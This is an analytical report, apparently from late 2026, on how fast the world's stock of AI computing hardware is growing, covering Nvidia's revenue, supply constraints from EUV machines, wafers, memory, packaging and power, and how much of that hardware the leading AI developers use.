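That leaves a factor of about 1.5 between 2.2 and 3.3. Most of it comes from 2023 and 2024, when spending on AI chips grew much faster than capex as a whole. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products rose ninefold in two years, from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Capex growing at 70% a year would have risen less than threefold in that time. Hyperscalers must have moved money from ordinary servers and other projects into AI chips, or other buyers must have joined in, and probably both happened. Such a shift is temporary, because a company cannot spend more than its whole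 budget on AI.

Since 2024, sales have grown 2.5-fold a year, only about 13% more than 2.2-fold. Buyers other than hyperscalers can account for the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's data-centre sales to hyperscalers grew by 71% in the year to October 2026, almost exactly the capex trend. Sales to everyone else, including smaller cloud companies and industrial firms, grew by 195%. They now provide 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, up from 31% a year earlier.

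The timing of new generations also matters. Epoch AI's data from January 2026 make it possible to split Nvidia's growth between the first three quarters of 2024 and the same months of 2025:

| Quantity | Change over the year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips sold | × 1.25 |
| Average 8-bit speed per chip | × 2.3 |
| Computing power sold (H100e) | × 2.9 |
| Average price per chip | × 1.46 |
| Spending on chips | × 1.8 |
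| Computing power per dollar | × 1.6 |

Nvidia sold only 25% more chips, but the average chip was more than twice as fast. Computing power per dollar grew at twice its usual rate of 30% because Blackwell replaced Hopper during that year, so buyers got most of a generation's improvement at once. Higher spending still contributed more to growth than the increase in computing power per dollar. The split is approximate because Epoch AI uses one average price for each type of chip.

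Google's purpose-built chips also contributed a little. Per H100e, a seventh-generation TPU costs Google about $5,000, less than a third of what buyers pay for a B300. This comparison overstates Google's advantage, because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its suppliers but not its own design costs, whereas Nvidia's prices include a large profit. Still, cheaper chips add more computing power for each dollar spent, and Google's share of the H100e sold rose from 13% in the first three quarters of 2024 to 19% in the same period of 2025. Computing power per dollar grew 1.6-fold across all designers except Amazon, whose figures Epoch AI later revised. With Google's chips also excluded, it grew 1.47-fold.

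Together these causes are enough to explain the gap. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the underlying 2.2-fold growth comes from higher spending and one third from better chips. Smaller transistors account for only part of the improvement in chips.

### Nvidia's revenue as a check

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Annual growth has sped up from 66% in the same quarter of the previous year, when revenue was $51.2 billion (Nvidia, 2025).

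Revenue is not an independent test of Epoch AI's count, because Epoch AI calculates the number of Nvidia chips from it. It does confirm that the money is real, and company accounts are much firmer evidence than estimates of chip prices. But revenue and computing power can grow at quite different rates, for several reasons:

- A new generation usually provides more computing power per dollar. In the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold about 2.85 times as many H100e as a year earlier, by Epoch AI's estimate, while its data-centre revenue rose by only about two thirds.
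- Data-centre revenue includes cables, switches and other networking equipment, which have made up 15% to 20% of the total in recent years. If customers spend more on connecting their chips, revenue grows without any increase in H100e.
- Nvidia can raise prices, or sell a more expensive version of a chip that does no more 8-bit arithmetic, as it did with the B300.
- Nvidia's accounts do not include TPUs, Trainium or other companies' chips.

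In the year to October 2025, Nvidia's switch to Blackwell made computing power grow much faster than revenue. The difference was probably smaller the following year, because Blackwell already made up most of Nvidia's sales when that year began. The main exception was the new Rubin generation, which Tom's Hardware reports brought in nearly $20 billion, a little under a fifth of data-centre revenue, in the latest quarter, its first of production shipments. The effect on the stock depends on Rubin's price per H100e, but revenue growth of 110% and moderately better chips fit well with sales of computing power growing about 2.5-fold a year.

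Nvidia expects growth to continue at nearly the same pace for at least another quarter. Mint (2026) reports that the company forecast total revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to January 2027. Revenue a year earlier was $68.1 billion, so the forecast implies growth of about 91%, compared with 103% in the latest quarter. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers also rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware, mainly because it signed multiyear contracts for memory. Of the $390 billion, $203 billion falls in the financial year that begins in early 2027. These commitments are weaker evidence of future sales than the revenue forecast, because a company worried about a memory shortage may order more than it needs.

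### What happens if shipments stop growing

The stock can keep growing quickly for a while after shipments level off. Suppose companies had bought 13 million H100e in every year after 2025, the same number as in 2025, and retired none. The stock would have grown from 20 million to 33 million in the first year, a factor of 1.65. It would then have grown to 46 million, a factor of 1.39, and to 59 million, a factor of 1.28. The additions stay the same, but they make up a smaller share of a larger stock. In general, the stock grows each year by a factor of

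1 + (shipments during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

Conversely, a stock that is still growing by 65% a year may look healthy even though the industry that supplies it has stopped expanding.

Shipments have not levelled off, since the stock had probably reached about 42 million H100e by September 2026. The following table starts from the same 20 million and shows how the stock would grow if yearly shipments increased at different rates:

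| Assumption | Yearly growth in shipments | Stock growth, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments stay flat | × 1 | × 1.65 | × 1.39 | × 1.28 | × 1 |
| Spending stays flat, chips improve by 30% a year | × 1.3 | × 1.85 | × 1.60 | × 1.49 | × 1.3 |
| Spending grows by 23% a year, chips improve by 30% | × 1.6 | × 2.04 | × 1.82 | × 1.72 | × 1.6 |
| Shipments keep their recent pace | × 2.5 | × 2.63 | × 2.55 | × 2.52 | × 2.5 |

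The 23% in the third row is the growth rate of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's finding that capex, growing at 70%, would overtake this cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 if both trends held. After that, the companies would have to draw on their reserves or raise outside money to keep spending. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds.

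It is unclear how soon this will slow growth. Campbell Hutcheson, in a case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Investors will probably lend as long as AI revenue keeps rising quickly, but they can't fund 70% growth indefinitely. At that rate, the five companies' capex would rise from $770 billion in 2026 to about $2.2 trillion in 2028 and $6.4 trillion in 2030, more than 5% of today's world output. Growth in spending will almost certainly slow before then, unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster. If spending stopped growing, shipments would grow only through better price-performance, by about 30% a year, and the stock would take more than two and a half years to double instead of about nine months.

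## What limits how fast new hardware can be made and switched on?

Chip factories limited the supply of AI hardware in 2026 more than money, buildings or electricity did. Tom's Hardware reports that demand for Nvidia's products still exceeded supply in the quarter to October, although the company's data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year. An AI chip passes through several industries before it reaches a data centre. The step with the least capacity determines how many chips get there, and extra spending on any other step only builds up a stockpile.

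### Lithography machines

Manufacturers make chips on wafers, which are silicon discs 30 centimetres across. They build up the circuits in layers, and for each layer a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines.

Patel, in *Dylan Patel*, a March 2026 podcast interview with the founder of SemiAnalysis, calculates how many of these machines AI needs. To fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips, manufacturers must process about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing and no longer measure any part of the chip.) Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring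 the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it completes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes

A gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines. Together they cost around $1.2 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion.

ASML could make about 70 EUV machines a year in early 2026, and Patel expected it to make 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by 2030. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 of the machines. By 2030 they would have about 700, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the machines were used for nothing else. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts third-quarter sales at 17 EUV machines, which fits Patel's figure for 2026.

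His forecast for later years already looks low. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that ASML plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028. If this applies equally to EUV machines, ASML will make about 118 in 2028. ASML still expects to fall short of demand in both years, and some customers want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. The first phase of its new site in Eindhoven will not be ready until 2029, so until then it will also upgrade machines customers already own.

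ASML cannot expand quickly because its suppliers are small and specialised. Each lithography machine contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors, and Patel guesses that their maker, Zeiss, has fewer than a thousand people working on them. A new machine takes 12 to 18 months to deliver, according to Epoch AI. In 2026, however, a shortage of places to install the machines limited chipmakers more than the supply of machines did.

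### Wafers

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2026 nearly all the main designs, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, moved to its 3-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares come from SemiAnalysis' industry model, not from TSMC, and they include CPUs and networking chips for AI data centres. Smartphone makers were due to get about 437,000 wafers in 2026, which implies a total output of more than a million.

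Even if TSMC's output did not grow, the change in share would give AI 46% more wafers in 2027. A gain that large could not be repeated, because once AI has 86% of the wafers, taking all the rest would add only 16%.

The gain also depends on which chip is made. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the smartphone wafers would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, if buyers could also get memory and packaging.

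TSMC could not produce more because it had run out of cleanroom space, the nearly dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines. Patel says a chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build. TSMC had also started late, as its capital spending did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two more years.

TSMC has since sped up its expansion. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion and said it was converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) reports that new 3-nanometre fabs should start production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its output of 2-nanometre wafers in 2027.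 It is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from four or five in the past, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

The size of the shortage is uncertain. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the gap between demand and supply "very big" but gave no number. He also warned that his customers' forecasts are too high when added together. Several companies may each be counting on the same sales, and some may over-order because they fear a shortage.

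### High-bandwidth memory

AI chips store a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of ordinary memory chips, called DRAM, placed next to the processor. The largest makers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the HBM4 generation. Newer AI chips also carry more HBM. Rubin has 50% more than the first Blackwells, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, should have about four times as much as Rubin.

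Upcurious' *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* puts AI's share of the world's DRAM wafer capacity at 20% in 2026 and reports that DRAM contract prices rose by 40% to 70%. Memory makers also lacked cleanroom space, and one large new fab will not produce wafers until the second half of 2028.

Lower sales of phones and PCs would free a limited amount of manufacturing capacity for AI memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free 7% of the world's DRAM, equal in bits to almost 80% of the HBM that AI needed in 2026. But HBM needs three times the wafer capacity per bit, so the same wafers would yield only about 27% more HBM. A 10% fall in sales, which is more likely, would yield about 11% more.

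Memory makers had little financial reason to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, because ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that it earned them at least about as much as HBM did under existing contracts. Buyers who want more HBM will probably have to pay more for it in 2027.

### Packaging and testing

A finished AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The processor and its memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring that connects them. TSMC calls its version of this packaging process CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), and analysts measure its capacity in wafers a month.

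Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of just over 106,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, also reports a large increase, based on industry talk. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* gives TSMC's target for the end of 2026 as 140,000 a month. It also reports that Nvidia had secured about 650,000 wafers, roughly half of the year's total. That implies an average of about 108,000 a month, which is consistent with the 106,000 estimate.

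The number of finished chips may grow more slowly than the number of wafers, because packages are getting larger. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC now makes interposers 5.5 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once, and plans to reach 14 times that area in 2028. A wafer fits at most 15 interposers of the current size, or five of the larger size. The larger packages hold more processors and memory, so computing power per wafer falls by much less than the number of packages per wafer.

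Experts disagreed about how tight packaging capacity was. Chiam and colleagues described it in March as tight but easing, and TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) also saw the shortage loosen in the first half of the year. But in July Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." He was answering a question about competition from Intel, and a shortage gave him a convenient reason to welcome a competitor. Still, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) listed packaging among TSMC's shortages in September. One explanation is that TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match its wafer supply, so it has little to spare when it manages to produce extra wafers.

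Packaging is much easier to expand than wafer production. Chen says new packaging equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive. Buyers can also turn to other companies, such as Amkor, ASE and Intel.

Each chip must also pass electrical tests, which take longer as chips become more complex. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper, and that a Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Longer tests reduce the number of chips each test machine can handle. TSMC confirmed that it was short of testers and had to spend more on them.

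### Servers and their CPUs

Manufacturers then mount the chips in servers along with CPUs, ordinary memory, networking equipment and power supplies. Assembly was quick in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest cloud companies took about a month to bring Nvidia's Rubin systems into production, half as long as the previous generation took. But some cheap parts were scarce. Wei said there was a shortage of power-management chips, which TSMC makes with decades-old processes.

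Demand for CPUs grew because of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with many steps. An agent may write a program, run it, search files and open web pages. The model's own calculations run on GPUs, but the programs it starts run mostly on CPUs. Developers also use CPUs to train agents, because they have to run thousands of practice tasks at once.

These CPUs compete with AI chips for the same factory capacity. Nvidia's Vera CPU uses the same 3-nanometre process as Rubin and comes with up to 1,536 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as its predecessor. Some server CPUs also need advanced packaging. TSMC said it works with customers to divide its wafers between CPUs and AI chips. Nvidia expects its CPU revenue to more than double in the financial year that begins in early 2027. The H100e does not count CPUs, so spending on them slows the growth of the measured stock, even when the CPUs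 let a data centre get more work out of its GPUs.

### Data centres and power

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a large data centre usually takes one to two years to build, and a very large one up to three. Patel says that most now take less than a year and that Amazon has built some in eight months. Part of the difference may come from whether the figures include the time needed to get permits and a grid connection, which can be longer than construction itself.

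Large power plants take longer to build than data centres. Epoch AI allows two to three years for a plant, although American plants have historically taken two to six. Companies therefore order equipment early, and Patel says Google had already paid deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029.

By a rough estimate, construction does not seem to have been far behind chip sales. Companies bought about 26 million H100e in the year to September 2026. A B300 draws 1.4 kilowatts and counts as 2.5 H100e, and other equipment roughly doubles its power use, which makes about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, so the year's chips would need about 29 gigawatts. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts during 2026, enough for two thirds of them, and the remaining third is a plausible share for the rest of the world.

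TSMC reached a similar conclusion. It sent teams to look at American data centres and their power supply, because it did not want its chips to end up in storage. UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) reports that Wei was satisfied with what they found. Some projects ran late, including ones at Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but these delays mattered less than the shortage of chips.

### The tightest constraint in 2026

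Wafers were probably the tightest constraint over the whole year, with memory close behind. By the summer, packaging was tighter for some customers. The following table compares the steps. Most of the capacity figures are outside estimates.

| Step | Capacity in 2026 | Planned capacity | Time to add more | Role in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | About 70 a year | 30% more in 2027, and again in 2028 | 12 to 18 months for delivery, longer for a new ASML site | Not yet the limit |
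| 3-nanometre wafers | Over 1 million a year, almost 60% for AI | New fabs in 2027 and 2028 | 2 to 3 years for a fab | Probably the tightest |
| Memory | About 20% of DRAM wafers for AI | At least one large fab in late 2028 | 2 years or more | Close second |
| CoWoS packaging | About 106,000 wafers a month | 200,000 to 227,000 in 2027 | 7 to 9 months for equipment | Tightest for some customers |
| Testing | No public figure | No public figure | Up to 8 months for equipment | Short |
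| Server CPUs | Part of 3-nanometre output | Nvidia's CPU revenue to more than double | Same as wafers | Short, and competing with AI chips |
| Data centres and power | About 20 gigawatts added in the US | Turbines on order for 2028 and 2029 | 8 months to 3 years | Delays at some sites |

This ranking of limits is new. Packaging was the main limit in 2023 and 2024, and power caused the most concern in 2025. Companies eased both within a year or two because they could expand packaging and power capacity fairly quickly. The shortages of wafers and memory should last longer, since new supply depends on new fabs.

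### Orders placed years ahead

Chip suppliers have lived through several booms and busts, so they hesitate to build factories for demand that may disappear. Customers can reduce this risk by promising to buy. Nvidia has made $390 billion in commitments to its suppliers, of which $111 billion was new in the latest quarter. According to Tom's Hardware, $92 billion of the total falls in the financial year that begins in early 2028 and $26 billion after that. The contracts cover processors, memory, packaging and the boards that hold the packages.

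Nvidia also said it might pay suppliers in advance or help them finance new capacity, and it has guaranteed $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Such commitments can lead companies to decide to build sooner, but they don't shorten construction. Some of the money only determines who gets the existing supply. If Nvidia reserves memory that Google would otherwise have bought, the world's stock of AI chips doesn't grow any faster.

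### Do longer lead times slow growth?

Lead time is the time between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lead times grow with the size of the investment, because each increase in scale runs into a slower industry:

| Main constraint | A developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
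| Building a data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced fab | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investment grows about 10,000-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, while lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment.

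The argument also assumes that investors will expand in stages and check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. Epoch AI expects this because nobody knows how much a thousand times more compute would earn. If investors do this, longer lead times delay every later stage. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times it would take until about 2035.

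It may seem odd that the delay is five years, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. The reason is that the delays add up. Suppose OpenAI grows in stages of 2.2-fold, and the first takes one year. Each stage is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each takes about four months longer than the one before:

1 + 1.34 + 1.68 + 2.03 + 2.37 = 8.4 years

After these five stages OpenAI has about $770 billion worth of compute. Acquiring the rest takes almost another year, which brings the date to about 2035. This date is sensitive to the added delay. In one passage, Epoch AI mentions a delay of eight months per tenfold increase, with four months as a plausible alternative. The same calculation gives about 2033 with eight months and about 2032 with four.

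Epoch AI accepted that several measures could speed up construction, but did not expect them to prevent a slowdown. The developer xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size would typically have taken up to two years. Companies can put up several buildings at once, or apply for permits before they have funding. A government could also pay for everything in advance, as the United States did when it developed the atomic bomb.

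Events in 2026 support the claim about lead times. Developers' demand had grown enough to require new fabs, and the resulting shortages will probably last until at least 2028. But a new fab may take less than the estimated four to five years. NOWnews reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. TSMC may have prepared the site before the announcement, and it builds faster in Taiwan than in the United States.

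The predicted slowdown has not appeared. The world's stock of AI chips grew about 2.6-fold in the most recent year of data, and the leading developers grew faster than Epoch AI's trend. Patel expected OpenAI to have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would be worth over $250 billion, while the trend of 2.2-fold growth a year from $15 billion gives about $50 billion. The comparison is rough because the price per gigawatt includes buildings and applies to the newest chips, but even at half that price, OpenAI would be at more than twice the trend.

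Investors could judge demand from the chips already running, so they did not wait for each stage to finish. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone. According to Patel, some AI companies signed contracts to rent H100s at $2.40 an hour, although owning and running one costs about $1.40 an hour. With this evidence, Google could order turbines for 2029 and TSMC could build 20 fabs at once before seeing the results of the current round of construction.

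This weakens the argument's account of investors, but the physical delays remain. Part of the growth up to 2026 came from diverting wafers and memory from phones and PCs, and little is left to divert at 3 nanometres. If lead times are going to slow growth, they should do so between 2027 and 2030, when the supply of AI hardware can grow only as fast as new fabs open.

### How fast output could rise if money were no obstacle

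Within one year, unlimited money would add little to what companies already plan. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in the financial year that begins in early 2027. If a dollar also buys 30% more computing power, as it has on average, the computing power Nvidia sells would grow about 2.3-fold, or somewhat less if it raises its prices as planned. A buyer with unlimited money could outbid smartphone makers for the last 14% of 3-nanometre wafers and raise that growth to about 2.6-fold. The extra chips would also need memory, and there might not be enough.

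Companies could finish fabs they start now within three years, and the supply of EUV machines would then be the limit. If ASML makes 91 machines in 2027 and 118 in each of 2028 and 2029, chipmakers would have about 670 at the end of 2029. That is enough to make about 190 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else, or 95 if they used half the machines for AI chips. Output in the year to September 2026 was about 29 gigawatts. Chips have also become about 18% more efficient each year, judging by the A100 and the B300. Together, these figures give a five- to tenfold increase in yearly output of computing power.

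ASML and its suppliers could expand their factories within five years. If ASML's output grew by 30% in both 2030 and 2031, the same calculation gives an 11- to 22-fold increase.

| Time available | What companies could add | Increase in yearly output | Increase at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Packaging, fabs nearly finished, wafers from phones | 2.3- to 2.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
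| 3 years | New fabs, data centres and power plants | 5- to 10-fold | 16-fold |
| 5 years | More factories for EUV machines and their parts | 11- to 22-fold | 98-fold |

These rough estimates assume that EUV machines do not get faster and that a gigawatt of chips always takes the same number of passes. The longer-term figures could be too low, because ASML is steadily improving its machines, or too high, because they assume that memory makers and power companies keep up. But the gap between the last two columns is so wide that faster machines alone would probably not close it. Even with unlimited money, yearly output of computing power would probably grow 1.6- to 2.2-fold a year after 2027, compared with 2.5-fold recently.

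## How much of the existing hardware do the leading AI developers already use?

Slower growth in chip output would not immediately hold back the leading AI developers, because other companies use much of the world's AI hardware and the developers can take over some of it. How long they can keep doing this depends on how much they already use. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025.

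### Owners and users

Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned about 25%, and companies in mainland China together owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

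Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, shares Google's chips with cloud customers such as Anthropic. Meta Superintelligence Labs shares Meta's chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

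The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of what each developer used in December 2025, whether or not it owned the chips, with the 12 to 16 million H100e that were probably operating by then. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operating stock | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
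| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% | Google's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

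The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the operating stock if 16 million were running and 51% if only 12 million were. The 51% figure is too high because, if chips take longer to install, Google and Meta also had fewer running. Allowing for this lowers the share to about 47%.

Nobody has a full breakdown of who uses the rest of the hardware. Epoch AI thinks smaller language-model developers and companies that run freely downloadable models probably use some of it, and some probably goes to recommendation systems and AI for images, biology and robotics.

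### How Epoch AI estimates each developer's compute

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years, in units of electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this into H100e. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips and rents them for years at a time, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips it added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold around that time.

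An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network equipment, so one megawatt can run about 690 of them. A Blackwell in a GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e, so a megawatt of Blackwells provides about 1,210 H100e. In Epoch AI's model, OpenAI had about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, for an average of 945 H100e per megawatt. After allowing for rounding and other errors, the model puts OpenAI's capacity at 1,950 megawatts:

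1,950 × 945 ≈ 1.84 million H100e

The full model also includes OpenAI's older A100s, which do less arithmetic per watt, and gives 1.74 million.

The main risk is that OpenAI's gigawatt figure may include power for cooling and other building equipment, which would reduce the estimate to just over 1 million. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance. Its second method, which divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute by typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the first result.

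The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when OpenAI had 384,000 H100e as estimated from power and 506,000 as estimated from spending. Its compute therefore grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. The world's stock grew about 2.9-fold that year, so it is uncertain how much faster OpenAI's compute grew than the industry's.

The figures for the other developers rest on weaker evidence:

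- **Anthropic:** OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A competitor may have reasons to get this wrong, and Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. But Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, already held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere, so a total of around 1 million is plausible.
- **Google DeepMind:** Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, and its finance chief said that about half of its AI compute went to the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall.
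- **Meta Superintelligence Labs:** Meta had about 1.7 million H100e in operation, and Epoch AI assumes that the lab used about half. The documentation calls the evidence for this share "vibe-sy".

### How developers divide their compute

In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. R&D took a larger share in 2024, and Epoch AI found that most of that year's R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

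A developer's largest training run uses only a small part of its chips. Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. That was about an eighth of the computing capacity Epoch AI estimates Meta's AI lab had at the end of 2024, which was equivalent to 248,000 H100s.

This gives each developer a reserve of its own. Suppose OpenAI also used an eighth of its chips, about 220,000 H100e, for its largest run. It could make the run four times as large by adding all its other research chips, and six times as large by also adding half of its inference chips. It would not need to rent more chips, but it would have to stop its experiments and turn away paying customers. It could do this only once, since an eightfold increase would use every chip it had.

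### Growing by taking a larger share

Developers can also grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's hardware. If both growth rates stay constant, a developer's share changes as follows:

share after t years = share today × (developer's growth ÷ stock's growth)^t

Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the stock. Their compute quadruples every year while the stock triples, so their share rises by a third each year:

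20% × (4 ÷ 3)^2.5 ≈ 41%

20% × (4 ÷ 3)^5 ≈ 84%

They would double their share in about two and a half years and have over 80% in five years. The headroom, meaning the AI chips that the leading developers don't yet use, would then be almost gone. It would run out sooner if Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI also grew faster than the stock.

The starting share is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic had an estimated 18% to 24% of the operating stock in December 2025. The growth rates are less certain, because the stock grew only 2.6-fold in Epoch AI's most recent year of data. If the stock kept growing at that rate and the two companies still quadrupled their compute every year, they would reach 80% in early 2029. If their compute grew 3.2-fold a year, OpenAI's rate in 2025 by the spending method, they would reach 80% in about 2032.

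Plans for 2026 suggested the faster rate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would spend $50 billion on compute, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter, almost as much as in all of 2025. It could afford this because its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year. If both companies quadrupled their compute in 2026 and the operating stock grew 2.6-fold, they would end the year with 28% to 38% of that stock. The Signal (2026) reports that by August, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected them to control most of the world's usable compute by 2028.

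### What makes chips hard to redirect

Long contracts make many chips unavailable to the developers. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis' view that large cloud deals typically last five years, and Meta's contract with CoreWeave runs until the end of 2031. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that the Chinese company Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asia. Nvidia has told cloud companies to limit their business with Chinese customers, but this doesn't affect existing leases.

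Many of the other uses are also profitable. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% annual rise in the time people spend on Facebook and a 30% rise in the time they spend on Instagram videos. It has little reason to give up the chips it uses for recommendations unless its AI lab or an outside customer can earn more with them.

Chips that do become available may be spread across distant data centres, and links between data centres are much slower than links within one. Ten clusters of 20,000 chips in different cities can serve customers or run separate experiments, but they are much harder to combine into a single training run on 200,000 chips. The additional chips are therefore more useful for inference and experiments than for the largest training runs.

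A deal in May 2026 showed that a developer can nevertheless gain the use of another's large cluster quickly. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI had built for itself, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, almost a quarter as much compute as Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the capacity at both sites. SpaceX later agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October.

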